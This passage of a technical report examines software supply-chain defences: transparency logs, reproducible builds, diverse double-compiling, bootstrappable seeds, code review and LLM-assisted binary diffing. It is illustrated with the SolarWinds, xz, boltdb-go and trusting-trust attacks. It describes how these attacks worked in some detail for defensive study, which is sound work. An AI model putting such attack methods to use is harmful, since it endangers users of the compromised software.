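The other logs derive from Certificate Transparency. A browser trusts a bank's website because a certificate authority has vouched for the site's key, but a careless or hacked authority can vouch for an impostor. Since 2013, its public logs have shown which certificates each authority has issued, as McPherrin explains in *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (2025). Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* credits the logs with greatly reducing the number of wrongly issued certificates.

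agwa.name (2018) reported that Chrome relied on Google's own servers to check tree heads, and noted that asking anyone for an inclusion proof reveals which site the user is visiting. According to Valsorda, users' machines check inclusion proofs in newer kinds of log, instead of relying on promises of inclusion. Certificate logs have been moving to a cheaper design based on tiles. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority that also runs logs, scheduled its first-generation logs to close on 28 February 2026 (Aas, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, 2025).

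Go's installer queries its database about any public package version that the user's project has not recorded. If the version is also new to the database, the database fetches it and logs its hash. The installer stops if it gets no answer, since an attacker could otherwise defeat the check by blocking the connection. Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, an independent check on the log, had verified all 50,138,204 entries as of 15 February 2026. In a log of that size, an inclusion proof, which shows that an entry is in the log, needs at most 26 hashes.

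A public log protects users only if their machines check it correctly, and Go's developers fixed three faults in this checking in 2026. Until May, the installer accepted a package even if the database's answer contained no entry for it. A proxy is a server that relays packages and database answers to users, and a malicious one could get an altered package accepted by returning an empty answer, according to the Go team's advisory. The developers fixed the other two faults in August. One had let a malicious proxy forge up to two tiles (OSV, *GO-2026-6179*, 2026). The other had let a proxy and a database that worked together supply a package that was not in the log (OSV, *GO-2026-6180*, 2026).

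Nobody could have detected an attack that used either of the August faults by reading the log. The advisories mention no actual attacks, but they list all earlier versions as affected, so the faults may have been there for years. Valsorda, who had helped design the system seven years earlier, is credited with reporting the forged tiles.

Rekor, the log behind Sigstore, records signatures, including those on the provenance attestations of npm and PyPI packages. A redesigned version opened in October 2025 and runs alongside the original, which dates from January 2021. The new version launched without witnessing, which Sigstore promised in *Rekor v2 GA* to build in "soon". Sigsum, another log design, has witness cosigning built in.

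Google first logged the system images of its Pixel phones, then added its production Android apps released after 1 May 2026 and parts of Android that it updates separately. According to Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, if a Google-signed app from after that date is missing from the log, the company did not intend to release it. Users and researchers can therefore detect a "one-off" version even if its signature is genuine. Google says they can check the log with its published tools, but a victim who never runs them may not find out about the attack.

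One of Google's Android logs contains a test entry that somebody added by mistake. Google says it cannot delete the entry, and presents this as assurance that nobody can hide a malicious entry either. The entry shows only that Google has left this tree intact. It would still take witnesses to rule out a second tree shown to selected victims. By November 2026 Google had closed that log to new entries and kept it online for checking old releases.

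Apple's log is the closest of the five to what a shared inspector would need, since it covers servers that run AI models on private data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device encrypts each request so that only servers proven to run publicly logged software can read it, which means the check comes before any data is at risk. Apple also tries to prevent targeting by leaving the user's identity out of requests and sending them through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address.

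Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or once a newer version is available, whichever comes first. Until then, researchers may have only the fingerprint of code that is already handling people's data. In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and added an append-only ledger of the hardware there. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

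### Who reads the entries

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* distinguishes between checking that a log's operator behaves correctly and checking that the entries are safe to rely on. It warns that people often do some of these checks and assume they have done them all.

The evidence on operators is fairly encouraging. Source Spotter had no backlog in February 2026. When a certificate log went offline in January 2026, earlier than some monitors expected, those monitors raised alarms. The log's operators put it back online for readers "to help prevent alert fatigue" (Valsorda, *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, 2026).

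There is much less evidence that anyone systematically reads the entries for software. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes the security firm's work on rekor-monitor, which can alert maintainers when somebody signs a release in their name. In December 2025, almost five years after Rekor opened, the firm was still preparing the tool for production use. Maintainers had to set up their own monitor because Rekor had no hosted alert service like Go's GopherWatch. The new version of Rekor had also dropped the old search index, although Sigstore planned a replacement. Nobody seems to have counted how many maintainers use any of these tools.

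One malicious Go package went unnoticed for more than three years. In November 2021 somebody published a backdoored copy of BoltDB, a database that more than 8,000 other packages depend on, under the similar name boltdb-go. Go's mirror fetches a package the first time anyone requests it and, if the licence allows, keeps serving that copy (Google, 2023). After the mirror stored the backdoored version, the attacker pointed the same version number in the public repository at clean code. Anyone who installed the package still got the backdoor, but it no longer appeared in the code that people would read in the repository. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025) reported the package in February 2025, after the security firm Socket's scanner flagged the code.

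The log did not stop this attack. Everyone who installed that version got the same file, and its hash should have entered the public database when someone first installed it with the default settings. Anyone who compared that hash with the repository would have found a mismatch. The rule that a version can never change helped the attacker by keeping the clean replacement from reaching users. An alert service would not have warned BoltDB's developers if they had subscribed only to their own package's name.

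In May 2024, an outside researcher exploring Go's database one night counted more than 39,000 versions of a single package, and nearly 31,000 more under a different capitalisation of the same name (reverse.put.as, *abusing go infrastructure*, 2024). Go's documentation gives an innocent explanation for the double listing, but one person's curiosity is not a substitute for routine monitoring. There seems to be no public case of a software log exposing a targeted update. The logs may have deterred such attacks, but the record would look much the same if the attacks had happened and nobody had checked.

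### What a log would have changed

Monitoring works best against attackers who have stolen a maintainer's access. Maintainers know which releases they made, so an alert about any other release is strong evidence of such a theft. A monitor watching Rekor for TanStack's identity could have alerted the team to the malicious packages sooner than the outside researcher did. Someone would still have had to read the alert and realise that no release was due, which is harder in a project that publishes automatically several times a day.

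SolarWinds and Collin would have learned nothing new from an alert. The backdoored Orion updates were the company's own planned releases, so its staff would have recognised every log entry. Jia Tan was authorised to publish xz, so Collin had no reason to question a new version from him. Everyone also received the same file, so there was no special version for a log to expose.

The SolarWinds attackers sent their backdoor to everyone who downloaded the update, exploited only a small fraction of those customers, and stayed hidden for months. They might have preferred to send it only to their targets, which would have lowered the chance that somebody would find it. A log that customers' machines checked could have limited that option, because each special version would have needed a public entry. It would still have allowed them to send the backdoor to everyone, as they did.

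Investigators would have gained more from a public log. In December 2020, a permanent, dated list of hashes would have shown which file belonged to each Orion release, including the altered one from October 2019. Nobody could have swapped an old file for a clean one to hide the evidence, as the boltdb-go attacker did in the repository. If distributions had accepted xz tarballs only from a witnessed log, investigators could have ruled out another version made for a single distribution. But nobody could have told from the hash that Orion was backdoored without rebuilding the program and comparing the results.

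## Rebuilding software to check it

The most direct way to check whether a build machine added something to a program is to build the program again elsewhere and compare hashes. This works only if honest builds of the same source give the same file, and many don't. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the artifacts that the authors specify, bit for bit. Holger Levsen has worked on this in Debian since 2014 as part of the Reproducible Builds project, which involves more than 30 operating systems and programs.

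### Why honest builds differ

Most differences come from build details that a tool writes into the artifact, especially timestamps. In Levsen's list of common causes, the first six entries are all "timestamps".

| What varies | How it gets into the artifact | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tools write the current date into manuals and archives | Give every tool the same fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
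| Build path | The compiler records which folder the source was in | Build in a standard folder, or have the compiler replace the path |
| File order | A disk lists the files in a folder in no fixed order, and a tool packs them as listed | Sort the list first |
| The machine | Tools record its time zone or the version of its operating system | Fix the setting, or stop recording it |
| Random numbers | A tool invents an identifier for each file | Calculate the identifier from the file's content |

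Some causes of differences between builds are hard to find. Debian's condor package gave inconsistent results until one developer, following a hunch, found that the build was recording the version of the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system (Reproducible Builds, 2026, May report). In GNOME Clocks, an alarm-clock program, the sound files had different serial numbers from one build to the next until a developer switched to another audio converter (Reproducible Builds, 2026, February report).

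The project has written tools for this work. One is a file system that deliberately varies details such as the order of files, to show which builds depend on them. Another unpacks two artifacts and locates the differences between them. A third removes known kinds of variation from a finished build.

Signatures inside an artifact are harder to handle, because an outside rebuilder doesn't have the private key and has to leave the signature out of the comparison. Some tools can produce the same signature each time they sign the same data, but security researcher David A. Wheeler warned on the project's mailing list that naive ways of doing this can reveal the key.

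### Rebuilding what users install

For about ten years, Debian's main check was to build each package twice under different conditions and compare the results. This can show that a package builds reliably, but it can't reveal an intruder on Debian's official build machines, because neither build is the one Debian distributes.

Since late 2024, a service called reproduce.debian.net has tried to recreate the official packages:

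1. When an official build machine compiles a package, it also writes a "buildinfo" file, which records the build environment, including the versions of the tools it used.
2. The rebuilder fetches the package's source and this file, then assembles the same environment from archived versions of the tools.
3. It builds the package in isolation.
4. It compares the result with the package in Debian's archive.

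Paul Gevers, a member of Debian's release team, notes in *Re: bits from the release team* (2026) that some people call this the easy test because the rebuilder copies the original conditions. He answers that it is the test that matters to users, because it covers the binaries they run.

Relying on one rebuilder would only move the trust from Debian's build machines to whoever runs the rebuilder. Levsen counts five or six rebuilders for Debian, about five for Arch Linux and one for Fedora. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Debian machine installs a package only if enough independent rebuilders have confirmed it. Before each installation, the machine requests signed statements from two rebuilders that they got the same file.

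The demonstration also rejects a package if any of its dependencies fails the test, so a small share of failures can block a lot of software. On the example machine in Levsen's slides, 97.35% of the 2,268 installed packages were reproducible, but the other 60 would have prevented anyone from installing that exact system under the strict rule. A much smaller system could pass, and by June every package in Debian's basic container image for its development version was reproducible.

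### How often rebuilds match

The results vary enormously between collections of software.

| Software | Builds tested | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| Go toolchain | 2,672 official builds | 100% |
| Debian's next release, for ordinary PCs, May 2026 | Official packages | 97.2% |
| Debian's current release, for ordinary PCs, May 2026 | Official packages | 95.6% |
| NixOS package collection, 2024 | Packages rebuilt by researchers | Up to 93% |
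| F-Droid, a store for Android apps | 18,904 app versions that had matched when first published | 78% |
| PyPI | Rebuilds from a set of 12,180 popular releases | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the rebuilding tool |
| Docker images, which bundle a program with what it needs to run | Images built from a sample of 2,000 GitHub repositories | 2.7% |

Source Spotter rebuilt the Go toolchain, meaning the compiler and the programs that come with it. One team controls that toolchain and set out to make it build identically every time, whereas Debian has to fix tens of thousands of packages written by other people. Debian's stress test gives a pass rate similar to that of the real rebuilds. An undated table from Reproducible Builds shows that 96.3% of the 37,679 source packages in Debian's next release passed when built for ordinary PCs and 2.0% gave different results. Most of the rest failed to build.

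The NixOS figure comes from a study by Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann. NixOS describes each package's build environment precisely and keeps out anything undeclared. The same system had much lower rates in its early years, and the team concluded that the design alone does not guarantee identical files. Developers also had to fix individual packages.

In Debian's current release, only 82.7% of the security packages for ordinary PCs matched when rebuilt, which is below Debian's overall average. The sample is small, and all the failures came from 15 source packages. Still, users install security updates faster than any other packages, so there is less time for someone to notice a problem first.

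The low rate for PyPI doesn't mean that most Python packages contain something suspicious. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises the study, by Jens Dietrich, Spencer Sun and two colleagues at Oracle. They wrote a program that strips out differences it classes as harmless and then compares what is left. It accepted 60.2% of one tool's rebuilds and 78.9% of the other's, counting only cases where the source was equivalent. That makes rebuilding far more practical, but users have to trust the program's rules for which differences are harmless. An attacker could look for a malicious change that the program strips out, whereas an exact comparison of hashes would detect it.

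PyPI also lacks a standard way to rebuild packages and check them. Cannon (2026) argues in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI* that one could be designed without giving package authors any extra work. Even if rebuilds didn't match exactly, recording the tools used in each build would let users find out which packages were built with a tool later found to be compromised.

Rebuilds also get harder with time. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had confirmed were reproducible when it published them between 2018 and 2026. Of these, 83% still built, and 94% of those still matched. Missing dependencies caused about three-quarters of the failures. Arch Linux's rebuilder listed the search program grep as reproducible, but a user who rebuilt it got a different file because the build had fetched translations from a website. After an attack, investigators might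 want to rebuild an old release, such as Orion's October 2019 version. To do so, they need an archive of everything that went into it.

### Debian's rule of May 2026

According to Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026), the team decided that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". New packages normally enter Debian's unstable branch and then migrate to testing, which eventually becomes the next release. Since 9 May 2026, Debian's migration software has blocked this move for new packages that the rebuilders can't reproduce and for existing packages that are no longer reproducible.

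The rule is narrower than the team's slogan suggests. Packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible can stay there. On the day the rule took effect, these included most of the 512 source packages that failed on ordinary PCs. Maintainers can request exceptions, and the team can ignore results for particular types of processor. A failure doesn't yet count as a bug serious enough to remove a package from the release.

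Debian's formal policy is weaker still. Its wording since 2017 is that packages "should" build reproducibly. In May, Levsen's slides listed 2026 and 2027, with question marks, as the years when "should" might become "must". In July, Levsen (2026) replaced both years with "202?" in *bornhack.dk talk, WIP. almost there*. In the same edit, he made another goal firmer, writing that Debian should aim for no unreproducible packages in the main archive for the release after next. Fedora aims for at least 99% reproducible packages in version 45, but Levsen lists several areas with no easy fix, including the kernel and packages written in Haskell or Go.

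The ban on regressions may do more for security than the overall percentage suggests. Suppose a rebuilder checks a thousand releases, one of which an attacker altered during its build. At the better of the two PyPI rates, about 808 unaltered releases would also fail to match, and nobody would investigate 809 mismatches closely enough to find the altered one. At Debian's rate, about 28 unaltered releases would fail. Most of those would be packages that have failed for years, so a package that matched last month and doesn't match today would stand out.

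### SolarWinds and TanStack

Rebuilding works best against attacks like SUNSPOT, as long as the rebuild happens on a clean machine. A rebuild on the infected machine would have triggered the same file replacement, so the two builds would have matched even though both contained the malicious code.

Customers can't rebuild a program whose source is private, as Orion's is, and researchers are working on alternatives. Javier Ron and Martin Monperrus ran a compiler inside a system that produces both the compiled program and a mathematical proof that the program came from the claimed source and compiler. In principle, a customer could check this proof without rebuilding anything. Another system, Kettle, builds the program inside sealed hardware, which signs a record of the source, tools and results. Users have to trust the hardware's maker instead of the company that runs the build machine.

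A rebuild should also have exposed the TanStack packages of May 2026, despite their valid provenance. The malicious code came from a poisoned cache, so anyone who rebuilt from the commit named in the provenance, with clean downloads, would have got packages without it. The developers of DevGuard, a security tool, argue that independent rebuilds protect against tampering better than provenance alone. They build each of their releases on two platforms, GitHub's and one that the German government hosts, and compare the hashes.

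Rebuilding the npm package dforge-mcp would not have exposed the malicious code, because the thief had committed it to the repository and a rebuild from that source would have contained it too.

### Malka's test for xz

The xz backdoor falls between these cases, because its payload was in the repository but the script that activated it was only in the tarball. An ordinary rebuild of Debian's xz package would have started from the same tarball and produced the same backdoored library, so xz 5.6.1 would have satisfied the rule of May 2026 if that rule had existed two years earlier.

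Malka proposed building the software from both the tarball and the repository, then comparing the resulting libraries. They should be identical if the tarball adds nothing that affects the finished program. NixOS could do the repository build later, once the necessary tools exist. Comparing libraries instead of source files avoids many false alarms, since legitimate differences between a tarball and its repository often don't change the built library.

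Malka tried this on a clean version of xz and then on the backdoored version. Both times, the library built from the tarball matched the one built from the repository. NixOS had distributed the malicious release to its users, but its build did not meet the attack script's conditions, so the NixOS library contained no backdoor. The libraries differed only after Malka imitated those conditions. The one from the tarball was then 258 kilobytes, and the one from the repository was 210.

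He concedes that his title, which says NixOS could have detected the backdoor, is "a little bit catchy". Judging by his own experiment, the check would have found no difference on NixOS. Debian and Fedora could have made better use of it, since the backdoor was active in their packages. If either had built xz both ways in its normal environment, and the untampered parts built reproducibly there, the difference should have appeared before any user ran the program. Nobody seems to have run the test in exactly those conditions.

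The method also requires software that is already reproducible. Malka rebuilt the basic NixOS tools from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023, and xz was reproducible every time. On 12 of the dates, one or two other tools were not reproducible, but they were consistently the same ones. A distribution could therefore apply the test to the tools that normally pass.

Finding the right state of the repository can be hard outside a well-kept project. A team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences studied 2,984 Python packages and found that the version labels in the repository worked for about 85% of them. For the rest, reviewers who relied on labels would have had to examine more than 10.3 million commits. The team's method, which matches file contents, reduced that to under 65,000.

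A more basic objection is that Jia Tan could have put the script in the repository as well. Both builds would then have contained the backdoor, and every rebuilder would have confirmed the result. Malka's test would still have made the attack harder to hide, because the script would have become a recorded change that anyone following the project could read. How much that helps depends on who was reading, and Collin seems to have missed the typo that Jia Tan did put in the repository.

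### The charge of security theatre

In a Hacker News discussion of Debian's announcement (2026), one commenter said that reproducible builds would not have solved a single problem Debian had faced since work on them began. He argued that Debian's other procedures were enough and that volunteers had wasted thousands of hours on "security theatre". Another commenter answered that nobody claims reproducible builds can stop a project from publishing bad code. A third said that such builds let people audit the software supply chain, which benefits users in the end.

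The sceptic may well be right about the record, since nobody seems to have published a case in which a rebuild exposed an attacker on Debian's build machines. But Debian has tested its official packages this way only since late 2024. The stress tests of the previous decade could not have exposed such an attacker, so we can infer very little from the fact that they caught none.

A matching rebuild is informative even when there is no attack. If an independent machine recreates a package exactly, the official machine didn't add anything to it, unless both machines share the same corrupted tool. Debian's users can now check this for more than nine in ten packages, whereas before they had to assume it. Confidence in other procedures is harder to defend after SolarWinds.

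Making builds reproducible takes a lot of work. Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs related to reproducibility, and 262 patches were still waiting in May. The constant rebuilding also turns up packages that no longer compile. Including those, he counts 47,362 bugs in twelve years, or about 11 a day. Nobody has measured whether the same volunteers would have improved security more by reading code. They probably would have against an attacker like Jia Tan, but reading code was useless against SUNSPOT.

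### When every rebuilder has the same bad tool

Rebuilders normally copy the original environment, including its compiler. If the compiler is corrupt, they will all produce the same corrupt program. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described an extreme version of this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

A compiler is itself a program, and developers usually compile each new version with the previous one. Thompson's attack exploits that habit:

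1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.
2. He adds a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes into the result.
3. He compiles this source once and installs the corrupted compiler.
4. He deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of both the compiler and the login program is now clean. But anyone who compiles the clean compiler source with the installed compiler gets another corrupted compiler, so the backdoor survives from version to version. Thompson built a prototype. The attack depends on the compiler recognising its own source, so a large enough rewrite of that source could end the attack without anyone ever knowing about it.

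Wheeler's defence, called diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler with a different history. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source, and *T* the second compiler. Let *c*(*s*, *X*) be the file that compiler *X* produces from *s*.

1. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler: *A*₁ = *c*(*s*, *T*).
2. Compile the same source again with the result: *A*₂ = *c*(*s*, *A*₁).
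3. Compare *A*₂ with *A*.

*A*₁ will not match *A*, because different compilers translate the same source into different machine code. But if *A* is a faithful translation of *s*, the two should produce the same output from the same input. If developers made *A* by having the compiler compile itself, so that *A* = *c*(*s*, *A*), then *A*₂ = *c*(*s*, *A*₁) = *c*(*s*, *A*) = *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's changes and *T* doesn't, neither *A*₁ nor *A*₂ will contain them, so *A*₂ won't match *A*.

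*T* must translate *s* correctly and must not contain the same hidden change, but it doesn't have to be a good compiler or even an entirely trustworthy one. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, which is hard if different people wrote them in different decades. Wheeler demonstrated the method on real compilers, including GCC (the main free C compiler) and one he had corrupted on purpose.

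The proof assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input. An uncompromised compiler that doesn't build reproducibly can fail the comparison because of something as minor as a timestamp. This was once a practical obstacle, since Malka's rebuilds showed that GCC was not reproducible on NixOS from 2017 to 2021.

### One altered tool in NixOS

Thompson's attack needs a compiler, and diverse double-compiling checks only the compiler. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, showed that a simpler program can have the same effect. Like other distributions, NixOS has to be built from a bootstrap seed of already compiled programs. Its seed contains about twenty, including a C compiler. The researchers instead altered a small utility in the seed that cleans up compiled programs and never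 reads source code.

The researchers built a complete graphical installer for NixOS without changing any source code or build instructions, and the build had no failures. Of the 3,791 programs in the installer that they could run from a command line, 3,790 carried their change, which only printed a message. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions skip the altered utility. The programs were written in several programming languages, more than a single corrupted compiler would normally reach.

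The researchers also ran NixOS's functional tests for the installer, which imitate a person using graphical programs and installing the system, and none failed. The result is limited evidence about detection, because the tests check whether programs do what they should, and a program can pass while also doing something extra. But these are the tests developers would ordinarily rely on.

Rebuilding from the same seed would reproduce the change exactly, so independent rebuilders would confirm the altered programs as genuine. Diverse double-compiling would not reveal the change either, since both compilations would use the same altered utility. The final build tools no longer referred to the original seed, so a list of their run-time dependencies would not have included it. When NixOS rebuilt the utility from clean source, the new copy was altered too.

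Malka and colleagues demonstrated this attack under conditions they chose. A real attacker would first have to replace a file in the seed, for instance by breaking into the machine that publishes it or by persuading maintainers to accept a new one. The prototype was easy to find, and its technique depends on how NixOS builds packages, so it may not work elsewhere without changes. But the researchers altered every program they could to measure the attack's reach. A real attacker could alter very few of them and wait years for one target, which would make the change much harder to notice.

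If five rival parties each compiled the inspector's software on their own premises but started with the same downloaded tools, one corrupted file in those tools could compromise all five builds and still produce matching hashes. Groups that plan to rely on independent rebuilds would do better to start from tools with different origins.

### Starting from 357 bytes

The Bootstrappable Builds project tries to remove the problem by making the seed small enough for people to inspect all of it. GNU Guix, a distribution similar to NixOS, starts from a 357-byte program that can do little more than turn typed codes into machine instructions. That program builds a minimal assembler, a tool that translates very simple instructions, and the assembler then builds a better one. Further steps produce a simple C compiler, then a modern one, and then everything else. Each step starts from source code that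 people can read.

An auditor has to analyse millions of bytes of machine code if the seed is twenty compiled programs, but several experts could each work through every instruction of a 357-byte seed and compare notes. Camlboot applies the same idea to the programming language OCaml. Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis presents a C compiler that can be built from readable source with any standard Unix shell, the program that interprets typed commands. Since several independent shells exist, a user could repeat the build with different ones and compare the results, which combines bootstrapping with Wheeler's method.

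The 357-byte seed has not been fully adopted. Malka wrote in March 2025 that developers were adapting it for NixOS, but the 2026 experiment still began with the larger seed. Even with a tiny seed, the processor and operating system that run the first step could interfere. Using different machines reduces that risk but does not remove it.

A tiny seed also can't guarantee that the source code is harmless, and a longer chain of build steps adds more source to read. The malicious xz release entered NixOS during the bootstrap. Malka's comparison came after that stage, so he had to assume that the first copy of xz could not tamper with the build of the second. He thought such an attack would be extremely complex. The following year, he and his colleagues showed that an altered build tool could pass its change to a later copy of itself and to almost everything else in an installer.

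## Whether people and tools notice a malicious change

If a maintainer puts a backdoor in the public source, someone has to notice it by reading the change or by running a tool that flags it, because rebuilding cannot expose it. There is little good data on how often people succeed.

### The Linux kernel experiment

In August 2020, Wu and Lu, two researchers at the University of Minnesota, tested Linux kernel reviewers without telling them. *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* describes three patches, each under five lines, that they emailed to kernel developers under an invented identity. Each patch seemed to fix a small problem but also created a use-after-free bug, which makes a program keep using memory it has already given up. Attackers can sometimes exploit such bugs to take over a machine. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked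 good, the researchers would immediately point out the flaw and send a correct version.

The software researcher Derek Jones complained in *software engineering experiments sell the idea not the results* (2021), a post on The Shape of Code, that the paper never gives the outcome of the three submissions, and he said that the developers had spotted all of them. The kernel's Technical Advisory Board also investigated and found that developers had "caught or ignored" every incorrect change, according to Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"*. The board concluded that the review process worked, but an ignored patch stays out of the kernel whether or not anyone would have noticed the flaw. The number of attempts is also unclear, since the board's timeline, which appears in a message from board member Kees Cook, lists five emails rather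 than three.

Jones also objected that three patches are too few for meaningful statistics. If reviewers catch only half of such patches, they will still catch all three one time in eight.

Wu and Lu got more useful numbers from accidental bugs. They collected use-after-free bugs from January 2015 to August 2020, some that reviewers had blocked and some that had entered the kernel. The catch rate, or the share that reviewers blocked, was 56.6% for the baseline group, between 36% and 42% for three kinds of bug that Wu and Lu expected to be harder to see, and 19.4% for bugs that appear only when parts of the program run at the same time.

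Wu and Lu call these rates upper bounds, because nobody has found every bug that got through. That is right only if they found nearly all the blocked bugs too, and they may have missed some, because a reviewer who rejects a patch for another reason may never mention the bug. The rates also describe honest mistakes, whereas an attacker can choose the kind of bug that reviewers usually miss and try again after a failure. Even at the baseline rate, someone who sent three flawed patches would have an 82% chance of getting at least one accepted, if reviewers judged each one independently. In practice, reviewers may become warier after catching one.

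That happened to the University of Minnesota in April 2021, when more questionable patches arrived from its researchers. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's patches and to review all its earlier ones, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. Of 435 accepted changes, 349 were correct, 39 still needed fixing, and later changes had already fixed another 25. So reviewers had accepted at least 64 faulty changes from one university, about 15%. Cook stressed that flaws of this sort were unintentional, and many may not have affected security. They are still stronger evidence than the planted patches are that faulty code regularly passes review. We can't use them to calculate what share of faulty patches reviewers catch, because nobody counted the ones reviewers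 had rejected.

### Testing reviewers without their consent

The university's ethics board had decided that the experiment was not research on humans and exempted it from its rules. On 26 April 2021, Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper, writing that they had studied the kernel community without appropriate consent and approval. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota apologised for the extra work. That work included a second review, and David A. Wheeler noted in the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) that the Technical Advisory Board had thanked 85 developers for helping with it.

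Some commenters there thought the outrage was excessive. One argued that a bad patch is nothing like a medical experiment, and that a real attacker would have sent the same patches and never admitted it. A researcher who had complained to the conference replied that wasting people's time without their consent is a harm, and that publicly funded universities must meet a higher standard than private companies.

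Another exchange suggests a better way to run such a test, modelled on the fake phishing emails that companies send their own staff. Those emails are generally acceptable because someone senior has authorised them and employees have agreed to monitoring. The leaders of a software project could announce that they will plant flaws during the year, without saying when, and have a trusted person stop any that reviewers approve. With enough planted flaws, the project would learn how often its reviewers catch them, although reviewers who expect a test may read more carefully than usual. The five parties with a shared inspector could write such tests into their agreement.

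### What practitioners say

In 2025 a US research centre for supply-chain security held two private meetings where practitioners discussed malicious changes, among other topics. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first, attended by 18 people from 17 companies. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) covers the second, attended by 12 people from six US government agencies.

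Both groups found it very hard to judge intent from code. Participants from industry said they could infer intent only from what a change does, and an accidental bug can do the same damage as a deliberate one. A participant in the government meeting said an attacker who copied a well-known programming mistake could always claim to have made it by accident. Disguised code is a better clue, since reviewers can often tell that someone has scrambled it even if they can't work out what it does.

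One industry participant suggested reviewing a contributor's whole history instead of single changes. That history would have been weak evidence against Jia Tan, the xz attacker, because nearly all of his changes were useful. Another remark, that build scripts are "where everyone has blind spots", fits the xz case better. At the government meeting, one person said that nobody really reviews open-source code, despite the popular belief that enough readers make every bug easy to find.

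The participants disagreed about what to do. Some assume that any change could be malicious, and some organisations check the identity of every open-source maintainer they rely on. Others put more weight on a supplier's record or a project's reputation. Participants at both meetings favoured more support for open-source maintainers. Wu and Lu report that the kernel's developers receive more than 400 bug reports by email per day and that open-source maintenance relies mainly on volunteers. But no one at either meeting measured how many hours maintainers spend on review, what they earn or whether they have a successor.

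People at such meetings can reliably describe what their own organisations do, but not what share of malicious changes they miss, because they know only about the ones somebody found. The summaries also leave out who said what and rarely indicate how many people agreed. The two groups' similar views are weaker evidence than they seem, because the organisers first gave the government group an overview of the industry discussions.

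Researchers can answer part of the question about succession from a project's public records. In *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks*, Yan, Luo and colleagues (2026) scored 66 important Debian packages, partly with a language model. They rated 53% of the projects as high-risk for how easily a contributor can gain authority over the code, based on measures such as how many accepted proposals this usually takes. They found that 35% kept binary files among their tests, as xz did. These percentages depend on the team's thresholds, and the team considered 319 packages but included only ones with a usable GitHub repository. The scores matched several features of the xz case, but the team had designed them with that attack in mind. The scores would be better evidence if the team had used them to identify a project before someone attacked it.

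### Tools that would have flagged xz

The xz payload reached the compiled library from files that looked like test data. In *Build Code is Still Code*, Pappas and Gazzillo (2026) propose giving each phase of a build access only to the files it needs, so that the compiling phase could not open test files. Their prototype, Foreman, runs each phase, checks which files it opened, and prints a warning if any were off limits, but does not yet block access. On the malicious version of xz, its warnings listed exactly the two files that contained the payload.

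The researchers wrote the rule for xz by hand, knowing where the attacker had hidden the payload. Someone could have written this sensible rule earlier, but small changes to it matter a lot. If the researchers had also barred the configuration phase, which prepares the build, from opening test files, Foreman would have raised dozens of false alarms, because that phase has legitimate reasons to open them. An attacker who knew the rule could also put the payload in a folder that the compiler is allowed to read. Pappas and Gazzillo count SolarWinds as the same kind of attack, but Foreman can't yet distinguish reading a file from changing it, and a rule against opening source files would make every build fail the check because the compiler has to read them.

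Another approach is to examine the finished program, which should reveal malicious code wherever the attacker hid it. Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Diff Summarization Using Large Language Models*, built a system that works as follows:

1. A standard tool compares the old and new versions and lists the functions that somebody has added, removed or changed.
2. It translates their machine code into something closer to source code.
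3. A language model summarises each function and rates how sensitive its behaviour is, for example whether it opens network connections or overwrites files. A formula turns the ratings into a score from 0 to 10.
4. The model reads the summaries of the highest-scoring functions and decides whether the update is malicious.

The team compared the backdoored xz library, liblzma, with an earlier version. The malicious functions scored among the top five of the 79 that differed. OpenAI's GPT-5 classified the update as malicious, and its output described some of the new behaviour as "atypical for liblzma". The smaller GPT-5 mini also gave the malicious functions high scores, but after processing its own summaries it classified the update as benign.

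This result is promising, but the test favoured the system. The researchers knew that the update contained a backdoor and chose which two versions to compare. OpenAI released both models more than a year after the attack, so their training data may have included published analyses of it. A distribution using the system in February 2024 would have had to pick out xz from all its other updates, with weaker models.

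In a larger test, the same team added three pieces of malware to six open-source projects, which gave 98 clean updates and 294 malicious ones. At its best setting, GPT-5 mini detected 64% of the malicious updates, and 98% of the updates it flagged were malicious. The 98% figure is so high partly because three-quarters of the updates in the test were malicious. The published results imply that the model wrongly flagged between 4% and 9% of the clean updates, depending on whether the calculation uses the overall or the per-project figures.

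### Looking for new behaviour

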